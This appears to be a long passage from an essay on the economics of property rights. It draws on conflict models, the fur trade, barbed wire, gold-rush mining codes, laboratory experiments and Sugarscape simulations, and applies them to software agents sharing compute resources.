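These models pool everything, so they don't distinguish guarding one's own output from seizing someone else's. Grossman separates the two. Each agent has a claim to some resources and divides its time among defending that claim, attacking the other agent's claim and producing. If an agent spends *h* on defence and the other spends *g* on attack, the agent keeps a fraction 1/(1 + θ*g*/*h*) of its claim, where θ (theta) is the effectiveness of attack relative to defence.

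When both agents choose at the same time, no claim is fully secure. With θ at 0.5, each agent keeps two thirds of its own claim and takes a third of the other's. Both end up with the resources they started with, but if resources and time matter equally in production, each has spent 31 percent of its time on attack and defence. Lowering θ to 0.1 makes defence much more effective, but each agent still loses 14 percent of its time, because an agent that expected no attack would stop defending its claim, and an undefended claim is worth attacking.

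The order of moves can change this. In *Swords or Plowshares*, Grossman and Kim (1995) looked for a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody invests in offensive weapons and all claims are fully secure. According to Grossman, it can arise if agents choose their defences first and cannot undo them, and if θ is small enough.

In a simpler case, one holder has a claim worth 1 and spends *h* guarding it, and one raider sees *h* before deciding whether to attack. The raider's first bit of effort gains it θ/*h* per unit, and that effort could have produced 1 per unit elsewhere, so the raider stays away if *h* is at least θ. With θ at 0.2, the holder can spend 0.2, lose nothing to the raider and end with 0.8. With θ at 0.8, full deterrence would leave the holder with only 0.2. It does better to spend 0.31 and let the raider take 37.5 percent of the claim, which leaves the holder with about 0.31.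 In this version, the holder deters attack completely when θ is 0.5 or less and accepts some theft when it is higher.

Deterrence requires defenses to be in place before a raider decides whether to attack. File permissions and credentials can meet this requirement because an operator can set them before any other agent arrives. The raider must also be able to see that an attack would waste effort, and must care about that. The coding agents that retried failed commands during a memory shortage might have kept attacking anyway.

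Better weapons can sometimes lead to less theft. Anderton (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, reports that another model by Grossman and Kim predicts that as attack becomes more effective, appropriation goes from none to full predation and then falls back to partial predation. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a model of two states to argue that a larger advantage for the attacker can sometimes lead to better outcomes. Making attack harder may therefore not help at every step, though both models allow for a defence strong enough to prevent attack altogether.

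Deterrence may also take time to become worthwhile. In Grossman and Kim's *Predation and Accumulation* (1995), a family that builds up capital over generations at first tolerates predation, and spends resources on deterring it only once its property has become very insecure. The generations that deter predation have safe property, but they accumulate capital more slowly than those before them.

### More rounds, reputations and outside help

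The models so far cover a single round between parties that will not meet again. The waste may be just as large when nobody fights. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider parties that arm first, then negotiate, and fight only if talks fail. If they divide the pot by their chances of winning, each still spends half its resources on arms, because arms improve its bargaining position. Nobody attacks, and each ends with 0.5. An observer who counted thefts would find none and might conclude that property was secure.

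Dividing the output differently can reduce the waste. Suppose fighting would destroy half of the output, and the parties agree that each gets what it could expect from a fight, plus half of what peace saves. Arms now affect only part of the settlement, so each party spends a third of its means on them and ends with 0.67. Agents that share a norm for splitting the gains from peace can thus be better off even if they don't trust each other enough to disarm.

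A long future can make parties more likely to fight. Suppose a fight would destroy all of this round's output, but the winner would control both parties' means from then on and never need to arm again. The winner would get 2 in each later round, so a party with an even chance of winning expects 1 per later round, compared with 0.5 in every round under an armed settlement. With one later round the two options are equal, and with more than one, fighting is better. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) study this choice for states, where settlement also preserves trade but has to be renegotiated under threat each time. For software agents, much depends on whether a victory lasts. If an operator can restart a defeated agent with its quota intact, the winner gains nothing permanent. This may discourage fighting, but easy restarts can also encourage it by making defeat less harmful, as the last section's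 arithmetic showed.

Parties' expectations about the future also affect how well weapons deter violence. The paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026) argues that lethal weapons can keep the peace where people get high returns from investing in their livelihoods. Where returns are low, the risk of death discourages investment, people have less to lose, and deadlier weapons make the violence worse. Stability also depends on income in Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), where a population without a ruler lasts only if conflict is not too decisive and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive.

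Repeated meetings can make claims secure. If agents look far enough ahead, each may be able to promise credibly not to attack the other's claim, since an attacker would lose future cooperation. Grossman accepts this argument but thinks it is not the whole explanation, because claims also seem fully secure in some cases where the parties do not meet repeatedly. Repeated meetings would also give weak protection among agents that keep no memory of past dealings or can return under a new name.

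In Grossman's model, if law or a shared norm adds enough protection relative to a claim's value, nobody attacks it even when the holder puts no resources into defence. A large enough fixed cost of attacking also prevents attacks.

Duffy and Kim's model shows why a group might need an authority even when deterrence would benefit everyone. Each member chooses to be a producer, who divides time between work and defence, or a predator, who only takes. If attack and defence are equally effective, half the members become predators, the producers spend half their time on defence, and everyone ends up with an income of 0.25. Slightly more defence by all the producers would make predation yield less than work. But if the predators disappeared, each producer would want to stop spending time on defence, and predators would return. An authority that can force every producer to spend just over half its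 time on defence ends predation and raises everyone's income to about 0.5.

That is still only half of what they could have if nobody needed defending. Duffy and Kim also assume an authority that earns exactly what a producer earns. An operator that runs only some of the agents on a shared system has different interests, and may do better by protecting its own agents and letting them take from the rest.

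## When property rights appear: Demsetz and the frontier record

Many valuable resources have no owner, even where secure claims would leave their users better off. The economist Harold Demsetz proposed in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) that exclusive rights appear once their benefits exceed their costs. His essay contains almost no data, and later economists and historians have mostly tested the idea on the North American frontier.

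### The thesis as an inequality

Demsetz starts from *externalities*, which are harms or benefits that people ignore because making them consider these effects would cost too much. A hunter who kills a beaver leaves fewer for everyone else but has no reason to count that loss. To *internalise* the loss is to make him bear it. If he alone may hunt a stretch of river, he bears the loss when he kills a beaver too early.

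Exclusive rights have costs of their own, because people must agree on boundaries, mark them and keep others out. According to Demsetz, rights develop when

gain from internalising > cost of defining and policing the rights.

Suppose four families hunt the same rivers, and each beaver they spare this year becomes three by next year. A family that spares one can expect to catch only a quarter of the three, or 0.75, so it does better to kill the beaver now. With its own territory, it could wait and take all three, a gain of 2 pelts over killing the beaver now. If each territory has 10 such beavers a year, the gain is 20 pelts. Suppose also that marking and guarding a territory costs 60 a year in trade goods. When a pelt fetches 2, the gain is worth only 40, so no family sets up a territory. Territories become worthwhile once the price rises above 3, and at a price of 5 the gain is worth 100.

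Holding the cost of guarding at 60 favours the thesis, because a higher price also attracts poachers, who raise that cost. In the last section's example of a holder and a raider, the effort needed to deter the raider grows in proportion to the value of the claim. If guarding a territory always cost as much as 30 pelts sell for, a gain of 20 pelts would not justify it at any price.

Demsetz thought that rights adjust through gradual changes in custom and court decisions, in a partly "hit-and-miss" way, and he did not assume that anyone does this sum. He also thought that arrangements that deal well with externalities last longer in societies that care about efficiency.

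Demsetz also explained why the right to exclude makes bargaining easier. In his example, a farmer on common land offers to pay an engineer to stop building a dam. The engineer can agree, but anyone else could still build one, so the farmer would have to make a deal with everyone. If the engineer owned the site, one deal would be enough. An agent that paid another to use less of a shared API quota would have the farmer's problem, since any third agent could use up the freed quota.

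### Hunting territories and the fur trade

Demsetz took his main case from two anthropologists. Frank Speck had found a long tradition of family hunting territories on the Labrador Peninsula. Eleanor Leacock then studied the Montagnais (now usually called Innu) around Quebec and found no sign of private land in Jesuit accounts from 1633–34 and 1647–48. By the early eighteenth century, families near Quebec were dividing up their hunting grounds. An account from 1723 describes hunters cutting their crests into trees to mark boundaries, and by the middle of the century the territories were fairly stable. They were oldest and most developed near the early centres of the fur trade.

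Demsetz argued that overhunting mattered little while people hunted only for food and a few furs for their own use. The fur trade made furs more valuable and hunting more intensive, and because forest animals keep to small areas, a family could protect its stock. Some families divided their territory into quarters, hunted a different one each year and kept a central tract in reserve. Demsetz noted that no similar rights developed on the southwestern plains, where animals roamed widely and had little commercial value.

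Scholars have disputed both the timing and the strength of these rights. McManus (1972), in *An Economic Analysis of Indian Behavior in the North American Fur Trade*, noted that anthropologists had not settled whether the territories existed before Columbus. If they did, the fur trade cannot have created them. He also noted that Demsetz had not tested his claim, and Demsetz had written that a rigorous test would take much more work.

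The rights were limited even in Demsetz's own evidence, which includes a rule that a starving hunter could eat another family's beaver if he left the fur and tail. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis describe a wider custom, which they call the Good Samaritan principle and trace to McManus. Outsiders could not take furs for trade from another family's territory, but they could hunt there for food. This insured everyone against a failed hunt. Speck reported retaliation against trespassers, but McManus cites several cases in which nobody tried to punish or exclude them. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, holders had a right of exclusion with a large exception, and they lacked the right of alienation because they could not sell their right to take beaver.

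Elsewhere, the Hudson's Bay Company was competing with French traders and offered hunters better terms as the London price of a beaver pelt rose from about 5 shillings between 1713 and 1722 to about 12 between 1746 and 1763. Company records show that its post at Fort Albany took in about 19,000 beaver skins a year between 1700 and 1720, nearly 23,000 a year in 1748 and 1749, and only 3,600 in 1770.

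Nobody counted the living beavers, so Carlos and Lewis estimated their numbers with a simulation. In their model, a population of X beavers grows by aX − bX² a year, so growth is small both when there are few beavers and when the land is nearly full. Hunters can sustain the largest yearly catch by keeping the population at half of what the land can support. The simulated stock stayed near that level until the 1730s, then fell to about half that level. In *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (1993), Carlos and Lewis found falling stocks around three posts but overharvesting only around the two where French competition had raised prices.

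Demsetz expected higher prices to bring about rights that protect the animals, but here they brought decades of overhunting. The depletion doesn't refute his account of Quebec, because it occurred outside the Montagnais lands. Carlos and Lewis blame the combination of higher prices and customs that weakened the incentive to conserve. Weak rights alone would not explain the decline, because rights over food animals were even weaker, yet game seems to have stayed plentiful until at least the nineteenth century.

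Family territories can protect animals when the families keep control. Feit (1983) found from ten years of data that harvests by the Waswanipi, a Cree community in northern Quebec, stayed below sustainable levels. However, *Common Property Resources and Hunting Territories* argues that intruders can turn a territory back into open access, much as newcomers did to the fishery at Valença.

### Barbed wire on the Plains

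Terry Anderson and Peter Hill applied the same reasoning to the American West in 1975. They argued that settlers put more effort into defining and enforcing rights to land, cattle and water as those resources became more valuable or as enforcement became cheaper. Barbed wire was one of their main examples, and *Barbed Wire* (Hornbeck 2010) later measured its effects.

A farmer on the Plains could hold title to his land and still lose his crop to someone else's cattle. In many places the law gave him no compensation unless he had built a proper fence, and wooden fences were expensive where there were few trees. Joseph Glidden, an Illinois farmer, patented a practical barbed wire in 1874. The price of barbed wire fell from $20 per hundred pounds that year to $1.80 in 1897. The Wilson Quarterly's *Good Fences Make Good Farms* reports that American output grew from 1,500 tons in 1876 to around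 200,000 in 1900.

Wire saved farmers the most money where wood was scarcest, so Hornbeck compared counties with different amounts of woodland. Between 1880 and 1900, the share of farmland that farmers had improved, for example by ploughing it, rose by 19 percentage points more in counties with no woodland than in counties with 6 percent. There was no comparable difference in growth before 1880, or after 1900, when all new fences were wire. The share also did not rise more in counties with 6 percent woodland than in counties with 12 percent, where timber had always been easier to get. Crop productivity rose 23 percent more in the counties with no woodland during the 1880s. The whole increase came from crops that cattle could damage, with none in hay, which was less at risk.

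This is better evidence than the fur trade provides, because the cost of exclusion fell for an outside reason, cheap steel, and land use changed where the cost fell most. But it supports a narrower claim, because the farmers already had titles and the wire let them enforce part of a right they already held. Changing the law seems to have had less effect. Some states reformed their fencing rules, and Kansas let its counties make cattle owners pay for damage to unfenced crops, but such payments were hard to enforce on the frontier. Some of the gain may also have come from farmers controlling their own herds better. Hornbeck doubts this explains most of the gain, since cattle production barely rose and the affected counties specialised in either crops or cattle.

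Cheap fencing also caused conflict. Farmers and stockmen put up fences, legally and illegally, and their disputes led to fence-cutting wars that ended only in the late 1880s. People may also enclose more than is good for the community as a whole, because whoever builds a fence considers his own gain but not the losses of those he shuts out.

### Claims in the gold fields

Miners who reached California after the discovery of gold in January 1848 found almost no law about who could dig where. The American military commander, Colonel Richard Mason, had abolished the Mexican mining rules and put nothing in their place. The federal government had already failed to police mines much closer to Washington. It leased lead mines in the Midwest from 1824 for a 10 percent royalty, but by the 1830s many miners and smelters had stopped paying.

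In August 1848 Mason expected few disputes over gold because there was "room and enough for all". As crowds arrived in 1849, miners began to accept that a tool left in a hole meant someone was still working it. They then met to write codes for each mining district, without a state to back them, much as whalers had customs about who owned a harpooned whale. The rules appeared as crowding made them useful, which fits Demsetz's theory.

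The economist John Umbeck interpreted the codes as contracts that gave each miner secure, exclusive rights in return for giving up violence. Karen Clay and Gavin Wright dispute that the rights were secure in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012). The chapter builds on Clay and Wright's 2005 study. They examined 52 codes written between 1850 and 1852.

| Provision | Codes that include it |
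|---|---|
| Size of a claim | 52 |
| Number of claims a miner could occupy | 47 |
| Requirement to work the claim | 42 |
| Sale or transfer | 36 |
| Settling disputes | 24 |
| Definition of abandonment | 4 |

A miner who stopped working his claim could lose it to a *claim jumper*, someone who took over a claim he considered abandoned. The codes allowed this, and Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law?*, say it was the most common way to get a claim. To recover a claim, a miner had to show that he had been there first and had obeyed the work rules. Courts then had to decide what counted as work and whether illness or a lack of water excused stopping. Clay and Wright describe the result as "chronic insecurity and litigation".

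They attribute the difference from farmland to miners' search for rich claims. Most claims were poor, and a miner usually worked one only long enough to find that out before moving on. A claim holder might therefore soon want someone else's claim. People without claims could also attend the meetings, and they had no reason to vote for rules that let early arrivals keep the whole district.

McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, likewise calls the earliest claims barely more than rights of use. McDowell (2011) found that gold rushes in Australia, West Africa, South America and Southeast Asia also had small claims that depended on active work. This suggests that the pattern comes from gold mining in general, although the Californians also borrowed from Spanish and Mexican mining law, which already required miners to work their claims.

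Both sides of this debate agree that the codes kept violence down. The United States also built the world's leading mining industry despite insecure claims. Demsetz's inequality may help predict when miners would want rules, but it doesn't explain why they chose rights that lapsed with disuse.

### Farming and property together

In Demsetz's account, property rights develop after something becomes more valuable or easier to guard. The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argue in *Coevolution of Farming and Private Property during the Early Holocene* (2013) that this order does not fit the beginnings of agriculture. They hold that the first farmers produced no more than foragers did, so farming was not a better technology that then led to new rights.

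Farming and private property each depended on the other. Clearing and planting land made little sense if the harvest had to be shared with everyone, as foragers' food normally was. Yet foragers could not easily adopt private property, because wild plants and animals were too scattered to mark and defend. Crops, houses and tame animals were easier to defend, so property became practical once people farmed. In Bowles and Choi's simulations, the two emerge together, but only rarely. The simulations show only how this could have happened, because nobody recorded the property customs of the first farmers.

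If they are right, both sides of the inequality can change, because rights affect what people produce, and what people produce affects how hard the rights are to police. A group could therefore remain without property even if it would be better off adopting property rights and changing what it produces at the same time.

### Who decides, who gains and who can block

The inequality compares totals, but users decide based on their own gains and losses. Suppose that dividing up a shared resource would leave four of its ten users better off by 17.5 each and the other six worse off by 5 each. The net gain is 40, yet a majority would vote against the division. If the four could fence off the resource without the others' consent, they might do so even if they gained only 5 each and the others lost 10 each, a net loss of 40.

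Demsetz did not explain how a group chooses its rules. Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* proposes extending his argument into a constitutional theory. Gold camps chose their rules at meetings open to men without claims, which produced rules that favoured newcomers. In Kansas, the rules were settled through county politics, and stockmen opposed the law that would have made them pay for damage. In other cases, such as radio spectrum and internet addresses, an authority assigns the rights.

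Demsetz also gave little weight to who gains from property rights. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, resources would end up in the same uses whoever received the rights, except where the change in wealth altered what people wanted. In one of his examples, a slaveowner with clear title has to consider what slaves would pay for their freedom, so he takes the cost of their labour into account just as he would if they were free and he had to hire them. By this test the two arrangements can be equally efficient, although under slavery people have to buy their own freedom.

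A resource can also go to waste because too many people have the right to exclude others from it. The legal scholar Michael Heller called this an *anticommons* in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). He described shops in Moscow that stood empty after the end of Soviet rule while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several parties held rights over each shop, and any of them could block its use.

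Blocking can happen even if every owner is willing to sell. Suppose 100 agents want to run a job, and the most each would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If one owner holds everything the job needs, it earns the most by charging 50, and 50 agents run the job. If the job needs four resources with four separate owners, each earns the most by charging 20 when the others also charge 20. The total price is then 80, and only 20 agents run the job. Together the four owners earn 1,600, less than the single owner's 2,500. Demsetz recognised that more owners make bargaining harder, but he used this to argue against communal property, where nobody can exclude anyone. Dividing a resource into many private claims can cause the same problem.

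### What would tip the balance for agents

The following claims about agents are inferred from these cases, not from observing agents. Agents should gain more from exclusive rights as crowding increases, since they need no rule for sharing a plentiful quota. The gain may also be larger than current use suggests. If agents avoid long jobs because another agent might interrupt them, anyone reading a log of current jobs will see little need for secure claims, just as anyone surveying foragers would have seen little need for property in crops.

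Easy logging makes policing easier, much as barbed wire did on the frontier. Suppose an agent gains 4 by taking another's processor slot, and loses 10 if the others identify it and shut it out. If they catch 30 percent of takers, the expected loss is 3, which is less than the gain. If logs raise that to 90 percent, the expected loss is 9, which deters the agent if it responds to such losses.

The cost rises again if agents can get new identities cheaply. If an agent can return under another name for a cost of 1, being shut out never costs it more than 1, and even perfect logs won't deter it. Limits on holdings would fail in the same way. Nearly all the mining codes limited how many claims a miner could occupy, but an operator that can register 100 agents could hold 100 claims and cast 100 votes at the meeting. Tying each agent to a verified operator would restore the penalty and the limit,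 but paying for verification adds to the cost side of the inequality.

Requiring agents to work their claims, as the mining rules required of miners, would free the slots held by zombie processes. It would also revive the dispute over what counts as work, since an agent could issue trivial commands to appear active. An alternative is a *lease*, an exclusive claim that lapses after a set time unless the holder renews it. Leases would also limit an anticommons among agents, because an unresponsive holder could block a job only until its lease expired.

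## Laboratory experiments on property among people

The California gold rush happened only once, so nobody can test whether the miners would have written different rules if the gold had been spread more evenly. In a laboratory, economists can run the same small economy many times and change one condition at a time. They pay participants, usually students, according to how well they do, and can leave out police and courts.

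### Trade where theft costs nothing

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, built an economy in which people could gain by specialising and trading but could also take one another's goods at no cost. In the basic set-up, which Wilson describes in an interview about his book *The Property Species*, participants make red and blue items in a virtual field and move them to a house. Nobody tells them that they can trade, so they have to discover it.

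Only some groups developed secure holdings and trade without outside enforcement. In those groups, participants organised themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would be better off without theft, and acted accordingly. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a demonstration in which people boldly took one another's items while players used a chat room, projected onto a screen, to scold each other into playing fair.

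In further treatments, participants could also choose private means of protecting their goods, which on average made outcomes worse. This is surprising because in Grossman's models a strong enough defence can deter theft altogether. One possible explanation is that people who can guard their own goods have less need to talk the others out of stealing.

A history of unenforced property rights can also make later trade harder. In Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, people in three virtual villages had to cooperate to import a good that was unavailable locally. Groups with such a history were worse at building the personal relationships that this trade required.

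### Theft that works like trade

*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010) compares people with simple software agents in an economy of this kind. The agents used hill climbing (trying small changes and keeping those that raise earnings) and reciprocity (treating others as others have treated them). Kimbrough tuned the agents until they behaved as people do when the game protects property. He then used them to predict what people would do when anyone could take anything.

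In five of the six sessions, the participants developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which they exchanged goods by taking them from each other. The prediction failed because the agents could not do this.

An example with invented names and numbers shows how such a convention can work. Ann makes red items quickly, Ben makes blue ones quickly, and both earn most from an even mix. Each makes ten items of the colour they are good at. Ann then takes five of Ben's blue items and leaves five of her red ones for him, which he takes. Both now have five of each colour, as they would after a trade, so both have reason to make ten again in the next round. Ann also has a reason to stop at five, because although she would gain in that round by taking all ten blue items, Ben could then take all her red ones or make only as many blue items as he needs.

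Each of these transfers looks like theft because the taker moves goods that someone else made. The only difference is that both sides expect the transfer and accept how much each may take. A monitor that flagged every unrequested transfer as theft would raise constant false alarms in an economy that was working well. Logs of software agents editing one another's files or drawing on one another's quotas could be just as misleading.

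When Kimbrough gave the agents the option of mutual taking, they adopted it and matched the human results again. They apparently had enough incentive to follow the convention but could not invent it. This match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because Kimbrough already knew what the people had done. His agents also followed a few fixed rules, so their failure to invent the convention is a poor guide to agents built on language models, which can propose new arrangements to each other.

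People sometimes stop taking altogether. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let participants whose supplies ran short at different times give, take or defend resources. Many began by taking but shifted over time to voluntary giving, which the instructions had not suggested.

### Who gives way to whom

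In the hawk-dove game, respect for possession is stable only if fighting does enough harm. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) looked for this respect among people who steered avatars around a virtual landscape and could forage or fight for food worth real money. When the food lay in patches, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win. When the food was spread evenly, damaging fights were rare and first arrivals had no advantage. This fits Hume's view that people need rules of property only for things they might otherwise fight over. But people who arrive first may also be quicker players, which could explain why they won, and the butterfly studies had a similar problem.

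Relative strength also affected how people divided territory in an experiment reported in *Territory in the State of Nature*. When resources were evenly distributed, players with equal ability to take them kept their ranges more separate than a model predicted. When resources were unevenly distributed, weaker players let stronger players' ranges engulf theirs more than the model predicted.

Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, separated possession from strength and skill by having 474 people play the hawk-dove game. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of six, were randomly paired within their group each round, and could not communicate. Each round was worth 50 tokens, or €1. If both partners played hawk, each lost 25 tokens. If only one did, that player got 50 and the other got nothing. If neither did, they shared the tokens at a small cost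 and got 15 each.

A visible difference told the two partners apart, and it varied across five treatments.

| Treatment | What told the partners apart | How it was decided |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | One held the 50 tokens | At random |
| Labor | One held the 50 tokens | Who positioned more on-screen sliders in a minute |
| Treasure trove | One held the 50 tokens | Who first entered a code hidden behind one of 25 squares |
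| Lucky red | Colour labels | At random |
| Master red | Colour labels | The same treasure hunt |

Players who ignored the difference would settle into playing hawk 7 times in 12 and average 6.25 tokens a round each. (Fabbri and colleagues give 7.5, but their payoffs imply 6.25.) If everyone used the difference to decide who yields, they would average 25. In theory, colour labels or a rule that the possessor yields should work just as well as respect for possession.

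Possession helped groups coordinate better than colour did. Whenever groups coordinated on possession, the possessor kept the tokens. They coordinated best when the possessor had earned the tokens. Possession gave no advantage in the fight, and the tokens were worth the same money to both players, so explanations of animal behaviour based on strength or breeding cannot apply here. The remaining explanations are the endowment effect and salience.

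The instructions never used the words "property" or "possession", but the participants, mostly students at an Italian university, had grown up with both ideas. The experiment therefore shows that people can carry a possession convention into a new game, but not where they got it. Law may be one source, since Fabbri et al. (2024) found that people in villages with formalised land rights took about 12 percent less from strangers.

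People seem to have weaker expectations of ownership for things that can be copied than for things that can't. Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023) reports that, in an experiment with copyable goods, participants who had never had intellectual-property protection did not call copying theft. Software agents trained on human writing might pick up both attitudes, but an experiment on people cannot show whether they do.

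### Whalers' rules in the laboratory

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that whalers, who hunted beyond the reach of any state, developed whatever rules kept their total costs lowest. British whalers off Greenland hunted right whales, which swim slowly. Under their rule, "fast-fish, loose-fish", a whale belonged to a boat as long as the boat's line held it, and anyone could take a whale that broke free. American whalers hunted sperm whales, which swim faster and could drag an attached boat under. Under their rule, "iron holds the whale", the first boat to harpoon a whale kept its claim while it stayed in pursuit, even if no line connected them. Unlike the British rule, which is a possession convention, the American rule protects a claim after possession has ended.

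*The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) tested whether different prey would lead people to different property rules. The 144 undergraduates, in 24 groups of six, steered stick figures that threw lines at their prey, moving circles worth $1 each. If two players caught the same circle, half its value was lost and each got 25 cents. If three did, each got 11 cents. An ordinary line cost 10 cents. A line that also marked the circle with the thrower's colour cost 20 cents, which was worth paying only if others would respect the mark. Between hunts the players could chat and transfer money. New circles appeared every period, so overhunting was not a concern.

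Participants played in pairs for 13 periods and then in groups of six for another 13. Six groups hunted slow circles, which a first line caught 75 percent of the time, and six hunted fast ones, which a first line caught 25 percent of the time. Wilson and colleagues counted how often a player threw a line at a circle that someone else was already pulling in, because each such throw risked wasting money.

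Over the last six periods, three of the groups with slow circles averaged 1.8 wasteful throws a period and the other three averaged 8.0. In each of the three less wasteful groups, someone had proposed a version of the British rule in the chat, in one case as "first tagged first served". One group agreed to steal only from a player who kept taking others' circles, and that player eventually stopped. The groups with fast circles averaged 4.3 wasteful throws, after adjusting for the extra lines that fast circles needed. All six of these groups threw more lines consistent with the British rule than with the American one, contrary to the prediction.

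Wilson and colleagues then considered whether whaling had selected for people who followed its customs. Whalers met often, and someone who ignored their customs might not have lasted, whereas the laboratory groups could not exclude anyone. To imitate this selection, they invited 12 people to each of six new sessions. After the 13 periods in pairs, they put the three pairs with the fewest wasteful throws into one group and the three with the most into another, without telling anyone. Over the next comparable six periods, the groups formed from the less wasteful pairs averaged 9.3 wasteful throws in total, against 29.3 for the others.

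Unsorted groups with slow circles had also averaged 29.3, so a few people who take from others may be enough to spoil a group. The statistical support is borderline, with six groups of each kind, and one group of frequent takers cut its wasteful throws from 12 a period to one. If the pattern carries over to software, an operator could make shared machines more orderly by replacing the agents that interfere most with others, even without rules about property.

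Finally, the sorted groups switched from slow circles to fast ones without warning. Wasteful throws began to rise in the orderly groups, and the rise was statistically clear in three of the six. One player suggested that everyone "just keep to the old rules". The orderly groups threw no more marking lines than before, while the other groups threw fewer and fewer. The rule that suited slow prey worked less well for fast prey, as Ellickson's theory implies, but no group replaced it with the American rule.

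The players had only about half an hour to find a new rule, while real whalers took much longer. They may also have misunderstood each other about which rule applied. In one orderly group, Green followed one of the two historical rules and demanded half of a circle that she had marked and lost. Teal followed the other rule, replied that Green had lost the circle, and paid her nothing.

The stakes were also far lower than at sea. Participants earned $27.59 on average, plus $7 for showing up, in a session of under two hours. They cared enough about the money to complain in the chat about losses from split circles, but losing a circle cost them at most a dollar rather than a season's income. Participants also supplied their own context for the game, comparing it to fishing, catching butterflies or hunting for Easter eggs, which all have their own customs.

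### Conflict between richer and poorer players

In the whaling experiment, everyone started with the same means. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox of power, Hirshleifer's prediction that poorer contenders gain on richer ones. Their 24 experiments with 279 people supported the prediction.

The prediction fails if conflict is decisive enough. In the earlier example of parties starting with 1.6 and 0.4, raising decisiveness (*m*) from 1 to 4 leaves them with about 0.84 and 0.15, so the richer party ends with a larger share of the total than it started with. Evidence that people follow the model's logic therefore doesn't mean the poorer party will gain from every conflict. Among software agents, a contest that one side can win outright with slightly more effort would favour whoever starts with more.

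People also fight less if they expect to meet again. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues had participants choose between production and appropriation, and found that repeated meetings greatly reduced appropriation because some groups stopped fighting altogether. These groups often fought a good deal first, and players had to send costly signals to reach peace. Without repeated meetings, letting defeated players destroy resources could also reduce appropriation by making victory worth less.

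None of these experiments let a winner eliminate a rival permanently, so they cannot test Garfinkel and Skaperdas's argument that a long future encourages fighting when victory is permanent. Fabbri and colleagues gave each player about 300 tokens at the start, enough to absorb 12 rounds in which both sides fought, to make bankruptcy unlikely. This made the players more like a software agent that its operator can restart than a person who could lose their savings.

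## Simulations and experiments with artificial agents

Unlike people in laboratory games, who already know what property is, artificial agents can start without that knowledge, so researchers can see whether respect for possessions develops at all. But whoever programs a simulated world also decides what its agents can do, and a simulation is informative about property only to the extent that its agents can take from one another. If the program lets only the owner pick up an object, the absence of theft is no evidence that the agents respect possessions.

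### A norm that helped everyone and died out

*Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes* (Flentge, Polani and Uthmann, 2001) adds property to Sugarscape, a simulated world that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in 1996. Agents wander a 50-by-50 grid, collect the sugar that grows there and use up a fixed amount at each step. They die of hunger or old age, and those with enough sugar can have children.

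Flentge and colleagues let agents mark cells as their own, but the program did not protect the marks. Some agents carried a trait, the "possession meme", that made them mark cells and avoid taking sugar from cells marked by others. Agents without it took sugar wherever they found it. Children inherited the trait from their parents, and neighbours could also pass it on.

When no agent had the trait, the population almost always died out unless each agent needed only two units of sugar a step, the lowest amount tested. When every agent had it, populations often survived with higher needs, especially if the agents could see far. This is because each cell grows one unit a step, and an agent that lands on a cell takes all its sugar. An agent that needs two units a step can live on two cells of its own by moving back and forth, since each cell has grown two units by the time the agent returns.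 Similarly, an agent that needs six units could live on six cells, but if others keep clearing those cells, it finds too little sugar to have children.

Respect for marks also wasted some sugar, because marks lasted until their owner died, even though an owner couldn't use marked cells that were out of its sight. When agents needed only two units of sugar per step, the world supported about 150 fewer agents with property than without. Leases might have reduced this waste by freeing unused cells.

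When half the agents started with the trait of respecting marks, the trait disappeared in all but two runs. Agents that ignored marks could collect from everyone's cells, so they had more children. Once they had replaced the agents that respected marks, the population usually died out.

The hawk-dove game would predict this collapse. In the game, the risk of injury deters intruders, but in this world the owner did nothing, so intruders lost nothing by taking.

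Flentge and colleagues then let agents that respected marks punish any violation they saw. If punishers lost nothing and violators lost four units of sugar, the norm often took over, particularly when agents could see far enough that many of them witnessed each theft. If only half of the respectful agents punished at the start, the penalty had to be about twice as high for the same effect.

Punishment worked less well when the punisher also lost units. When violators lost twelve units and punishers lost four, the share of punishers fell from the start, because agents that respected marks but left the punishing to others did better. As punishers became rarer, taking marked resources became advantageous again. An operator whose software detects and penalises violations automatically would be closer to the case where punishers lose nothing.

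The way traits spread also affected the norm. In a version where poorer agents copied their richer neighbours, the norm disappeared faster when nobody punished violations and became established faster when agents lost nothing by punishing. Operators who copy their most productive agents could have the same effect, spreading either respect for others' resources or theft, depending on which makes agents more productive.

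Flentge and colleagues also describe earlier simulations in which agents could attack one another over food. Conte and Castelfranchi (1995) found that when every agent followed a norm against attacking others who were eating their own food, agents attacked less often and were stronger on average and more equal. In a follow-up with Paolucci, only half the agents followed the norm, and those agents ended up weaker than the rest. They nearly caught up once they stopped extending the norm to known cheats and told their neighbours who the cheats were. Saam and Harrer (1999) gave agents unequal inheritances and let food renew faster for the stronger ones. Under those conditions, the norm increased inequality because it protected holdings that were already unequal.

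### Learning to keep others out

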